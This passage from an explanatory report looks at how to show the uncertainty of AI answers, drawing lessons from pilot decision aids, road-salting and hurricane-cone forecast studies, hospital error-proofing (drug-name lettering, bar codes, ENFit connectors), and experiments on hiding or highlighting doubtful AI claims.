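| Students reported a target | 34% | 52% | 77% |
| Students reported a target when there was none | 26% | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers overall | 70% | 62% | 70% |

Spain and Bliss treat the rise in false reports as a drawback of showing confidence, but some rise is sensible. When three in four images contain a target, a person who is unsure should say "yes", and will sometimes be wrong.

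The students' overall accuracy was more disappointing, at 70%. A student who ignored the images and answered "yes" to every red bar and "no" to every yellow one would have been right 75% of the time on both colors. With blurred images, when the students needed the aid most, their accuracy was about 64% on red bars and 53% on yellow ones. They adjusted their answers in the right direction based on the aid's confidence, but used it too little.

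The aid's description also influenced the students. Half had read that it was an advanced expert system and half that it was obsolete, though it performed the same for both groups. With blurred images and an orange bar, students reported a target 66% of the time with the "expert" aid and 53% with the "obsolete" one. A company's reputation could similarly affect how people read its chatbot's confidence.

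Spain and Bliss compared their aid with no aid, not with an on-off alarm. Paterno and colleagues compared ranked with unranked alerts, but the ranks reflected severity. So neither study shows how many errors people would catch with a graded alarm but miss with an equally accurate on-off one.

### What carries over to AI answers

The pilots had several advantages over someone reading a chatbot's answer. They were flight instructors, the aid had only a few possible messages, and they knew how often it was right. A tenant asking a chatbot about an eviction notice may know neither the law nor how often the chatbot is wrong. The answer may also contain dozens of claims, which makes it more like Price's drug plans than an icing warning.

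The aircraft also gave the pilots feedback. If a pilot pulled back and the aircraft kept losing lift, the pilot could tell that the response was wrong and might still have time to reverse it. But a tenant who follows bad advice may learn of the mistake only in court. Outside the cockpit, confidence displays should therefore work best for tasks with quick feedback, such as programming.

Designers can recreate some of the other advantages. A checker could use a few fixed messages, such as "no source found" and "the source gives a different figure", instead of showing a percentage on every sentence. The company could measure how often each message was right on its own product's answers and publish the result beside that message. Readers would see how reliable each kind of warning is, which is more useful than an average for the whole product.

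The comparison of status and command displays is relevant when a checker finds a conflict, because the interface can either describe the conflict or silently correct the text. The Wikipedia page behind Google's answer about Bob Marley's museum gave the opening year as both 1986 and 1987. An automatic correction could have replaced the right year with the wrong one, and the reader would have seen nothing unusual. A message that the source gives both years would show the reader what to look up.

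Ranking warnings by severity could also help. A chatbot could reserve its most prominent warnings for doses, legal deadlines and other details that do serious harm when wrong, and mark doubtful film trivia faintly or not at all. But a chatbot usually has even less information about its reader than an interaction database has about a patient. The same question about a blood pressure drug could come from a novelist or someone about to take a tablet. And as the hospital records show, even a warning about serious harm becomes less effective if it is nearly always irrelevant.

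Training offers little protection against alert fatigue, since the doctors who dismissed nine alerts in ten were experts. Their software made them respond to each alert, and some hospitals had pharmacists review the overrides. But a chatbot's reader can scroll past a coloured sentence without clicking, so the company may not notice when people start ignoring the colours. The shopping and medical experiments would not have detected this change either, because each lasted a single session, which is too short for people to learn that most flags are false.

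## Weather forecasts: freezing probabilities and the hurricane cone

People use weather forecasts for years and soon find out whether each one was right, which participants in single-session chatbot experiments don't get to do. Forecasts are also among the few everyday statements that come with a probability. Psychologists have tested whether the probability helps people make decisions, and American hurricane maps show how a picture of uncertainty can mislead them.

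### When to salt a road

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) reported in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* that people make better decisions when a forecast includes its uncertainty. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which Joslyn supervised, describes their road-salting experiments in detail.

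Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or below, they paid a $6,000 penalty. They then saw the actual temperature. Players who managed their budget well earned a few real dollars.

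Leaving the roads unsalted costs, on average, $6,000 times the probability of freezing. At a 10% chance of freezing that is $600, less than the $1,000 cost of salting, but at 20% it is $1,200, so salting is cheaper. The two options cost the same at 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent (the *cost-loss rule*).

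Readers can also use the rule to decide when to check an AI system's claim. In the first section's example of a checker paired with a better model, 14% of flagged claims and 0.5% of unflagged ones were wrong. If a check takes five minutes and always exposes an error, a flagged claim is worth checking when an error would waste more than about 36 minutes, compared with about 17 hours for an unflagged claim. Following a flag can therefore be worthwhile even when most flagged claims are correct, and how often the flag must be right depends on the reader's situation.

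### What the probability changed

LeClerc analysed the decisions of 284 students in four groups. One group saw only a temperature, such as 35°F. Another also saw a computer's recommendation on whether to salt, based on the cost-loss rule. The other two groups saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage ("20% chance") or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The average forecast error was 3.3°F in one half of the game and 6.5°F in the other.

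The table covers the 150 students who had the more accurate forecasts first. The first two rows show how much more per day, on average, their choices would cost in the long run than the best choices.

| | Temperature only | With recommendation | With percentage | With frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost, accurate forecasts | $140 | $127 | $91 | $89 |
| Extra cost, inaccurate forecasts | $521 | $459 | $355 | $320 |
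| Trust in the forecasts (out of 5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Salted needlessly at a 10–16% chance | 30% | 22% | 10% | 21% |
| Failed to salt at a 17–23% chance | 51% | 51% | 65% | 54% |

Students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than students who saw only a temperature. Larger forecast errors hurt both groups, but hurt the first group less. On a matched set of days when salting the roads was the right choice, the first group salted more often once the forecasts became less accurate (72% of the time, up from 64%), while the temperature-only group salted less often (58%, down from 63%).

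However, the benefit depended on which forecasts came first. Among the 134 students who had the inaccurate forecasts first, the four groups' decisions did not differ significantly, even after the forecasts improved. These students also trusted the accurate forecasts less than students who had started with them did. LeClerc concludes that lost trust could not be regained. Tiredness or a shrinking budget might also explain part of the difference, because these students got the accurate forecasts later in the game. Either way, a company that adds probabilities to its product after a run of bad answers may get little benefit.

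The last row of the table shows another weakness. At a 17–23% chance of freezing, when salting just pays for itself, students who saw percentages left the roads unsalted more often than those who saw only a temperature. A one-in-five chance sounds low, and most such nights did not freeze. Of the 155 students who saw the chance of freezing, only two described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Among those who reported a cut-off for salting, the average was about 31% for students shown percentages and 27 days in 100 for those shown frequencies, well above the 17% at which salting starts to pay for itself.

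### Recommendations and false alarms

The computer calculated its recommendations correctly from the costs and losses, but they barely helped. In the half of the game with inaccurate forecasts, the chance of freezing was always at least 26%, so the computer recommended salting every day. A student who obeyed would have had no extra cost in that half. But in the half with accurate forecasts, about 60% of the recommendations to salt came before a night without frost, and students abandoned the advice after only three days on average.

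In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the math behind the computer's recommendations to some students, and told others that following the recommendations would benefit them in the long run. Neither explanation raised the average value of students' decisions or their trust, compared with showing the recommendation alone. The mathematical explanation included the 17% cut-off, but students could not apply it themselves because the daily forecasts did not show the chance of freezing.

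In a third experiment, students who saw both the recommendation and the chance of freezing did much better than students who saw only a temperature. LeClerc considers this combination the best design, but the experiment had no group that saw only the chance of freezing, so it cannot show what the recommendation added. At low probabilities, students who saw both still failed to salt 60% of the time. An obvious design to try next is a forecast that states both the chance of freezing and the threshold for salting, such as "20% chance of freezing; salting pays above 17%".

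LeClerc then tested whether people would follow the advice more if it caused fewer false alarms. He reduced the penalty to $5,000, which made 20% the correct cut-off, and had the computer recommend salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% did not significantly change students' decisions, trust or compliance. Keeping it at 20% and showing the probability increased compliance and reduced the average daily cost from $1,050 to $991 (the best possible was $920).

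LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) addressed the same question in a journal article, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. The dissertation tested only a narrow range of false alarm rates, from 53% to 68% of the recommendations to salt, so we can infer little from it about hospital software, where nine alerts in ten may be irrelevant. But it supports telling readers how often a warning is right, since people can accept a false alarm more easily if they expected some.

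Students are used to numbers, which might make them unusually good at this task. But Joslyn and Savelli (2021) report in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* that later experiments in the same laboratory found similar advantages among people with a high school education or less.

### How the hurricane cone is built

The US National Hurricane Center, which forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, has published a "cone of uncertainty" since 2002. The cone is a shaded area on a map that starts at the storm and widens along its predicted path.

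To draw the hurricane cone, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center mark where they expect the centre of the storm to be at set times over the next five days. They draw a circle around each position, sized to contain two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors at that time range over the previous five years. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles (72 km) one day ahead, 95 (176 km) three days ahead and 200 (370 km) five days ahead.

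The two-thirds figure applies to each circle, and the share of storms that stay inside the whole cone may differ. A slow storm could be outside Thursday's circle but still inside the cone, and a storm inside the cone on Monday could have left it by Friday. The cone also covers only the path of the storm's centre, but wind and flooding can reach much further.

Since the radii come from past errors, every Atlantic storm in a season gets circles of the same size, whether its path is easy or hard to predict. The cone is therefore more like the icing aid's overall reliability than its updated confidence. It also changes size for reasons unrelated to the storm. In 2026, the Atlantic cone shrank by about 4–8% because recent forecasts had been more accurate. A town 205 nautical miles to the side of the storm's expected position on day five would have been inside the cone in 2025 but outside it in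 2026.

### Reading the cone as a growing storm

Many people think the widening cone shows the storm growing. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) showed University of Utah students either a cone or a set of lines representing possible tracks. In the cone group, 70% agreed that their display showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39% of the track group. Only 39% of the cone group recognised that their display showed forecasters becoming less certain about the path, compared with 53% of the track group.

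Few of these students had lived anywhere with hurricanes, but experience does not seem to prevent misreadings. Evans, Broad and colleagues, who published *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty” Graphic* (2021), surveyed more than 2,800 Florida residents and found that many had difficulty interpreting the cone, according to the University of Miami (2022). Joslyn and Savelli cite research in which even emergency managers mistook the cone for the size of the storm.

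People just outside the line may also think they are safe. That would be a mistake, because the storm's centre is outside the cone's circle for a given hour about a third of the time. It is less clear how many people make this mistake. Padilla and colleagues asked about places on both sides of the line, but told participants to assume that the storm would hit them. In *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues examined how the media and public read the graphic during the 2004 hurricane season, but did not claim that it caused particular evacuation decisions.

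The line is a poor guide to evacuation because the two-thirds standard doesn't account for what a household could lose. Suppose leaving would cost a family $1,000 and being caught in the storm would cost them $50,000. By the cost-loss rule, they should leave if the chance of being hit is above 2%, and it could easily be that high some way outside the cone.

### Possible tracks and the Center's own changes

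Showing a set of possible tracks avoids an outline that people could mistake for the edge of a storm, and the lines are densest where the storm is most likely to go. But individual lines also attract attention. Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students maps with two oil rigs, one closer to the middle of the forecast, and asked which would suffer more damage. Students chose the rig further from the middle in only 2% of trials when the closer rig was on a line, but in 44% when the further rig was on one. The lines were only a sample of the possible paths, so being between two lines did not make a rig safer. The same bias appeared when the researchers repeated the test with an "equal damage" option.

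The cone thus misleads people about the storm's size, and the tracks mislead them about particular places. *Multiple Hazard Uncertainty Visualization Challenges and Paths Forward* concludes that every available way of drawing hurricane paths causes some misunderstanding.

The National Hurricane Center has kept the cone and changed it gradually. At first, the radii were average errors over ten years. The Center has used the two-thirds standard and a five-year record since 2007. In 2024 and 2025, it tested a version that also showed storm watches and warnings for inland areas; earlier maps had shown them only for the coast. The new version became the standard graphic on or about 15 May 2026.

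Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* (2026) describes a survey of people in Florida and Georgia who saw either the traditional cone or the new one. The new cone made people better at identifying the areas under a watch, but it did not raise their sense of risk or lead them to plan more precautions. Better understanding is useful, but it is only a step towards better decisions, which are the standard this report uses.

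During the 2026 season, the National Hurricane Center also published an experimental cone alongside the standard one and invited comments until 30 November. The Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* explains that the new cone uses ellipses instead of circles. One axis of each ellipse reflects how far storms have run ahead of or behind the forecast, and the other how far they have strayed to the left or right. Both axes are based on the 90th percentile of past errors, the distance within which nine in ten errors fell.

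The Center expects a storm's centre to fall within each ellipse 90% of the time, which may be too optimistic. A storm inside the ellipse must be within the 90% limits for both kinds of error. If the two kinds are unrelated, only 81% of storms (0.9 × 0.9) will be within both limits, and some of those will still fall outside the ellipse because it has no corners. If the errors also follow a bell curve, about 74% of storms would fall inside. The Center may have enlarged the axes to allow for this. If it has not, it will find the mistake when it compares the ellipses with where storms went.

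### A range mistaken for a forecast

Readers can mistake even a simple uncertainty range for a definite forecast. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, tested forecasts that gave a best estimate and a range with an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. The range helped people judge what to expect and when to issue a freeze warning. But when it appeared as a bracket, 36% of participants took its upper end for the daytime high and its lower end for the night-time low, even though a prominent key explained each number.

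In their 2021 article, Joslyn and Savelli describe trying to fix the bracket by using broken lines and blurred ends, turning it round, and moving the key inside it. They also added a line connecting the day's actual high and low forecasts. People kept making the mistake. It almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the picture with the same information in words and numbers, and 94% of participants identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

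Experts make similar mistakes with colour. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which a third of professional forecasters read a deeper red as more rain, when it meant a higher chance of rain. An AI interface that shades doubtful words more darkly could have the same problem if readers think a darker shade means a more serious error.

Numbers in text can also be misread. In a German survey that Joslyn and Savelli describe, most people thought that a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. The chatbot users who took "85%" to mean that 85% of an answer was accurate made much the same mistake. A fuller label, such as "it rains on 30 of 100 days like this", at least shows what the 30% is a percentage of.

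### Dots for bus arrival times

A picture of uncertainty can work when people get enough practice with it. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), 408 people each decided up to 40 times when to go to a bus stop. They earned virtual coins for time spent on something enjoyable and for reaching their destination early, and lost coins for waiting at the stop. The coins determined part of their pay.

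The most successful display, a *quantile dotplot*, had 50 dots stacked along a timeline. Each dot stood for a 2% chance that the bus would come at about the time marked below it. If five dots were to the left of the eight-minute mark, someone who reached the stop in eight minutes had a 10% chance of missing the bus. Riders could work out this chance by counting dots, without knowing anything about probability curves.

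By the end, people with this display made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about five percentage points more than people who saw a single arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent. Text did worse overall, and how well it worked depended on which probability it gave. For example, a sentence giving the 85% chance of a bus arriving after a certain time doesn't much help a rider who wants to be 99% sure of catching it.

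*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that each pattern of arrival times in this experiment had a different average, so a perfectly rational player who knew all the patterns could have identified the right one from the average alone. The dots therefore helped more by making the uncertainty easier to use than by adding information such a player would have lacked.

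Feedback probably helps explain why the dots worked and the bracket didn't. After each choice, people saw when the bus came and how many coins they had won or lost, so a misreading cost them money and they could correct it. Their decisions improved by about five percentage points over the session with the best displays, but only a little with a single arrival time.

### Which AI claims get an answer back

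Forecasters also get feedback, which is the main reason they can safely publish probabilities. If they give a 20% chance of freezing on 500 nights, they can check thermometer readings to see whether about 100 of those nights froze. They can also score each forecast with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a freeze, 0 for no freeze). Lower scores are better.

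When the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% will get an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. One who says 0% to sound certain will average 0.20, and one who says 50% to be safe will average 0.25. Honest probabilities therefore score best, and exaggeration worsens a forecaster's average. The hurricane cone also depends on past errors, since each season's errors help set the size of later cones.

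This is possible because the outcome arrives within days, is clear, and does not depend on the forecaster's opinion, and because there are many similar cases. Few claims in a chatbot's answer meet all four conditions.

Among the things AI systems produce, code comes closest to weather forecasts in how easily it can be scored. A program can run the code against tests within seconds and record whether it passed, though the tests may miss special cases, as they did in the base 7 exercise. When an AI system predicts when a parcel will arrive or whether a machine will break down, the outcome also becomes known without anyone having to look for it. Whether a software package or court case exists is nearly as easy to check, because a program can look it up.

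Medical and legal advice is harder to check against outcomes. A patient may recover despite a bad answer, and a tenant may lose a case for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The outcome may take months, and the company will probably never hear about it. For a historical claim, such as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, no future event would reveal a mistake. Somebody has to check a sample of such claims by hand, as in the test of 400 answers described earlier.

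User complaints and ratings are a poor substitute, because people report only the errors they notice. The shoppers whom the AI tool misled about the Toyota 4Runner seem not to have noticed, so a company that treated their satisfaction as evidence of accuracy would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

A chatbot company would also need a separate record of errors for each subject and each new model. The Hurricane Center can use five years of errors because its methods change gradually, but AI companies replace their models several times in that time.

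Percentages are therefore easiest to justify for code and other claims that are scored automatically. For most other claims, a company can report what its checker did, such as finding no source, without attaching an untested probability.

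## Error-proofing in hospitals: drug-name lettering, bar codes and connectors

Few false claims in a chatbot's answer lead to an outcome that exposes them. When people can't learn from feedback what to doubt, a designer can try to make the mistake harder to commit. *Error-proofing* means designing a task so that it blocks or exposes a mistake without relying on anyone's attention. According to *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, the engineer Shigeo Shingo made the idea part of Toyota's production system. Some hospitals have since adopted it.

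Shingo distinguished devices that warn of a mistake from devices that stop it. Drivers can ignore a chime that warns them their seat belt is undone, but they cannot shift a car out of "park" without pressing the brake if the car is designed to prevent it. The Public Health Foundation's *Mistake Proofing* gives the example of a form that nobody can submit while a required field is empty.

Coloured figures, confidence scores and source links are all warnings. Safety specialists tend to rate warnings below devices that prevent a mistake. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* classes interlocks as "stronger" actions, checklists as "intermediate" and double checks as "weaker". Three measures to keep hospital patients from getting the wrong drug or fluid show how well this ranking matches results in practice.

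### Capital letters inside drug names

Hydroxyzine relieves itching, and hydralazine lowers blood pressure. To help people tell such names apart, many hospitals print the parts that differ in capitals, as in hydrOXYzine and hydrALAzine. This "Tall Man" lettering is a mild warning, because nothing stops a doctor who overlooks it from choosing the wrong drug. The US Food and Drug Administration adopted it by 2001, and many hospitals followed after the Joint Commission, which accredits them, recommended it in 2007.

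The laboratory results are encouraging. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) collected the error rates from experiments, including these.

| People tested | Names shown | Errors in lower case | Errors with some capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 laypeople | On mock drug packs | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| 56 younger and older adults | Pairs of different names | 17.2% | 11.1% |
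| The same 56 adults | Pairs of identical names | 19.6% | 22.3% |
| 144 health professionals | Confusable names | 22% | 16–18% |
| 40 engineering students | Different and identical pairs | 24.2% | 8.0% |
| 40 pharmacy students | Different and identical pairs | 9.8% | 4.5% |

Capitals helped the 56 adults tell different names apart, but they made slightly more mistakes when the two names were the same. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, the overall error rate would fall only from 18.4% to 16.7%.

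It is also unclear how much of the gain came from marking the differences. The health professionals did as well when the whole name was in capitals (16% errors), so larger letters may have been enough. In the student experiments, ordinary bold type worked better than capitals, and bold capitals worked best.

In *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors*, Zhong and colleagues (2015) looked for the benefit in pharmacy records from 42 American children's hospitals, covering more than 1.6 million stays between 2004 and 2012. The records did not label mistakes, so the team instead searched for cases where a doctor ordered one drug from a look-alike pair and someone soon replaced it with the other. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Tall Man Lettering Falls Short as Error Prevention Strategy* puts the rate of such switches at about 0.9 per 1,000 stays.

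If the lettering worked, the rate should have dropped, or started falling faster, around 2007. The researchers found no such change.

This evidence against the lettering is weaker than it looks. As Larmené-Beld and colleagues point out, nobody knows whether each hospital introduced the capitals, or when and for which names. The method could detect only mistakes that somebody had caught, and some of the switches may have been deliberate. The review also lists rates of 0.64 to 1.44 per 1,000 stays without the lettering and 0.50 to 0.75 with it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a modest benefit is still possible.

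Still, a large effect should have been visible, and the effect is likely to be smaller outside the laboratory. People in an experiment have little to do except compare names, and may know what the capitals are for. In one experiment, people responded faster to the capitals only when the researchers had explained their purpose. Capitals also cannot help when a doctor on a busy ward remembers or hears the wrong name.

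The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation, recommends the lettering and attributes the mixed evidence largely to differences between the studies and their limitations. It has joined a four-year research project to learn more. Research on coloured AI text is at about the stage that research on drug-name lettering had reached before the hospital study, with promising results from short sessions in which people had been shown the marks and asked to do one task.

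### Scanning a bar code before giving a drug

A bar-code system checks the drug at the bedside, just before the patient gets it. The nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and the software compares both with the doctor's order and gives an alert if there is a mismatch. The nurse does not have to notice that two drug names look alike, because the software compares codes.

In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), Poon and colleagues studied an American teaching hospital as it introduced bar-code scanning together with an electronic medication record. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the system.

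| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Doses with an error other than timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Doses with a potentially harmful error other than timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying orders into the record | 6.1% | 0% |

For every 1,000 doses, there were about 47 fewer errors, 15 of them potentially harmful. This is much better evidence than a preference rating or a laboratory task. However, the hospital did not assign units to the system at random, so other changes could have contributed to the drop. The electronic record probably ended the copying errors, since staff no longer had to copy orders by hand.

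Roughly one dose in 15 still had an error, perhaps partly because nurses can override a scanning alert by giving a reason. They need that option when a patient needs a drug urgently and the scanner is broken.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) watched and interviewed staff at five American hospitals for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes. According to one month of logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they gave.

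Judging by the logs, few of these nurses were rejecting a correct warning. Of nearly 32,000 overrides, nurses attributed about 24,600 to a scanning failure that they did not explain further, and some 5,000 involved a missing or unreadable bar code on the drug. Wristbands also failed because patients had chewed, soaked or removed them.

Other workarounds left no sign in the log. Nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband codes on doorjambs, supply cupboards and scanners, or wore them on their belts. Some scanned one package twice for a two-tablet dose, assuming the second was identical. When a computer cart would not fit through the door, a nurse might scan the patient inside the room while the warning appeared on a screen in the corridor.

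Scanning a copy of the patient's code on a doorjamb is in one respect worse than an override, which at least leaves a record that no check took place. The scan is recorded as a correct identification of the patient, so anyone who reads the record later will see a verified dose, even though the software checked only that two pieces of paper match.

Later systems had these problems too. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues observed nurses at four Dutch hospitals and found at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 doses. The odds of a workaround were more than five times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarises a Norwegian study in which nurses did not follow the scanning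 policy in more than half of the observations.

Scanning still helps despite workarounds, since the 6.8% error rate came from a working hospital where nurses could presumably take shortcuts too. Further effort should go into fixing the causes of workarounds. One group of hospitals in the American study replaced the batteries in all its machines after repeated failures, which probably improved scanning more than another reminder to scan would have.

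### Connectors that do not fit

A feeding tube carries liquid food to the stomach, while an intravenous line carries fluid into a vein. If both have the same fitting, called a Luer connector, someone can attach a feeding syringe to the intravenous line by mistake. ECRI's *Survey results reveal tubing misconnections are common and underreported* warns that this can cause infection, blocked arteries in the lungs and death.

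The international standard ISO 80369-3 specifies a connector for feeding equipment that does not fit an intravenous line. Manufacturers sell it under the name ENFit. The design physically prevents a misconnection, even when the nurse is exhausted, new to the ward and certain of being right.

But the connector only works where hospitals use it. The US Food and Drug Administration recognised the standard in February 2015, and the final version came out in July 2016, according to ECRI (2017). American regulators recommended the connector but did not require it nationally, and 24x7's *ECRI Institute Releases Alert Preventing Enteral Tubing Misconnections* reported that only California had made it compulsory at that point.

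A hospital could not switch all at once, because new syringes do not fit old tubes, including those already in patients. Manufacturers therefore sold adapters to join the two. The adapters kept patients fed during the change, but because they give one side the old fitting again, they also allowed the wrong connections that the new shape had prevented. TechNation reports that members of the suppliers' trade association stopped making both the adapters and the old tubes in July 2021.

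Two years later, 59.4% of respondents to a survey by Vizient, a company that buys supplies for hospitals, had completed the change (*How changing connectors could improve safety*). ECRI's *ENFit* attributes the slow progress to limited resources, supply problems and perceived faults in the design.

KFF Health News' *Promising Greater Safety, A Tiny Widget Creates Chaos For Tube Feeders* describes the disruption the new connector caused for people who feed themselves by tube, and quotes a researcher who worried that it could make doses less accurate. The trade association replied that the United Kingdom, where most hospitals had switched, had no reported misconnections or dosing concerns. That is only mildly reassuring, because hospitals often fail to report misconnections.

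The connector's protection is also narrow, since staff can still fill the syringe with the wrong food or attach it to the wrong patient's tube. Engineers could make it nearly foolproof because the shape of a piece of plastic can enforce the rule that a feeding syringe must not connect to a vein. Few rules about language are that simple. The rule that a quotation must match its source comes close, because a program can copy the words from the source so that the model cannot alter them.

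### Hiding doubtful text instead of highlighting it

An AI interface can hide doubtful claims or highlight them. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared the two approaches in an experiment with 148 IBM employees. Participants imagined they were journalists and read AI-written biographies of four people they had almost never heard of. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong.

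One group read the biographies unchanged. Another saw the wrong facts highlighted in orange, and a third saw the correct facts highlighted in blue. A fourth read versions with "[..]" in place of the wrong facts. The fifth read versions in which vague statements replaced the wrong facts, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s".

After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page, which they were to assume was accurate.

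| | Unchanged | Wrong facts highlighted | Correct facts highlighted | Wrong facts removed | Wrong facts made vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Opened Wikipedia | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Rated completeness (out of 5) | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 3.43 |

People made significantly better judgments with either form of hiding than with orange highlights. Neither form was significantly better than unchanged text, so the experiment does not show that hiding helps.

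The poor result for highlighting is surprising because the orange highlighting was always correct. Human reviewers had labelled the facts in advance, so anyone who rejected every orange fact and accepted the rest would have scored close to 100%. Perhaps some participants did not understand or trust the colour. The group shown highlighting also opened Wikipedia less often than the other groups, though that difference could be due to chance.

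The task may have made hiding look more effective than it is, because participants who were asked about a wrong fact the researchers had removed could notice that it was missing from the biography and guess that it was false. Ordinary readers are never asked to judge deleted claims. Hiding benefits them by keeping them from seeing the false claim, and this experiment did not measure that benefit.

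A real checker would also hide true claims. The imaginary checker from the first section flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones. Suppose the interface deletes whatever the checker flags. If 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, the share of correct claims rises from 90% to 97.6%, but the interface deletes 90 true claims. If only 20 are wrong, the share rises from 98% to 99.5%, and the interface deletes 98 true claims along with 16 false ones.

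Readers can check a wrongly flagged sentence in a few minutes, but they cannot check one that the checker has removed. If that sentence was the only warning that a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy, losing it could do more harm than the errors the checker removed. The participants rated the shortened biographies only slightly less complete than the originals, and the difference was not significant. Do and Geyer suggest that people who knew nothing about the subject could not tell what was missing.

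Vague wording keeps more of the text, but a vague statement can still be false. If the man never left home, "another country in the 1950s" is as wrong as "Paris". A vague statement is also harder to check, and useless to someone who needs the date. In the experiment, the researchers edited the vague statements by hand to remove such problems.

Participants' trust also rose when they read the cleaned-up biographies, which was reasonable as a judgment of the text because it contained no known errors. But participants were rating the AI system, and the model behind the text had got 43% of its facts wrong for everyone. Readers who see only the surviving sentences don't learn how unreliable the model is on obscure people, as they would from a page full of orange, and may trust it on the next subject, where the checker may be less accurate.

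Hiding text also lets a company raise its trust ratings without improving its model. An interface could reduce this problem by showing how much text it has removed and letting readers restore it. Do and Geyer propose something similar, in which hidden text appears when the reader hovers over the gap. That turns a stopping device back into a warning, which readers see only if they look for it.

### Requiring a source before a claim enters a record

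A stopping device can also act later, when someone copies an AI system's claim into a medical record, a court filing or a company database. The software would not save the claim until it had a source, much as an online form cannot be submitted with a required field empty. Readers could still see doubtful text in the draft, but it could not enter the record unnoticed.

*Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* describes hospital software that looks for a documented reason when a doctor orders certain drugs. If a doctor orders metformin for a patient with no record of diabetes, the software asks the doctor to add the missing diagnosis. The alerts also caught name mix-ups. A doctor who picks hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine has a good chance of noticing the mistake when asked why the patient needs a blood pressure drug.

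The question works because it draws on the diagnosis, which doesn't depend on how the drug's name is spelled, while capital letters are meant to make the doctor look more carefully at the same name. A required source for an AI claim should likewise come from somewhere other than the model's answer. If the model can supply the source itself, it may attach a real document that doesn't support the claim, as the legal research assistants did.

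The software can easily check whether the source field is empty, but not whether the source is good. People in a hurry could paste in the first link they find, and the record would show the claim as sourced, just as scanning a patient's bar code on a doorjamb records the patient as identified. Requiring an exact quotation, which a program can look up, would make this harder. A reviewer could also check a sample of the sources each month.

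A strict rule would delay many true claims. In Oumi's test, about a third of the claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited pages, though most of the summaries answered the question correctly. Someone would have to source, correct or remove each unsupported claim. Some true claims have no written source, such as what a patient told the nurse a minute ago.

The rule therefore needs an exception, such as a button marked "no source, entered on my own knowledge" that records who pressed it. If people use it for one claim in ten, about as often as the American nurses overrode their scanners, the log will at least show which claims have not been checked. If it becomes the usual way to save anything, staff will have the same alert fatigue as doctors who dismiss nine in ten drug warnings.

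### Making people answer first

Another technique is to withhold the AI's answer until the person has given their own. Having already studied the problem, they may notice if the AI's answer does not fit, whereas they might never have studied the problem if they had seen that answer first.

In *To Trust or to Think?*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions with 199 people who were choosing which ingredients to swap to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. The designs that reduced it most got the worst ratings. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, though others may have needed the help more.

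A later test with experts was less favourable. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not make them slower, although people often object that it would.

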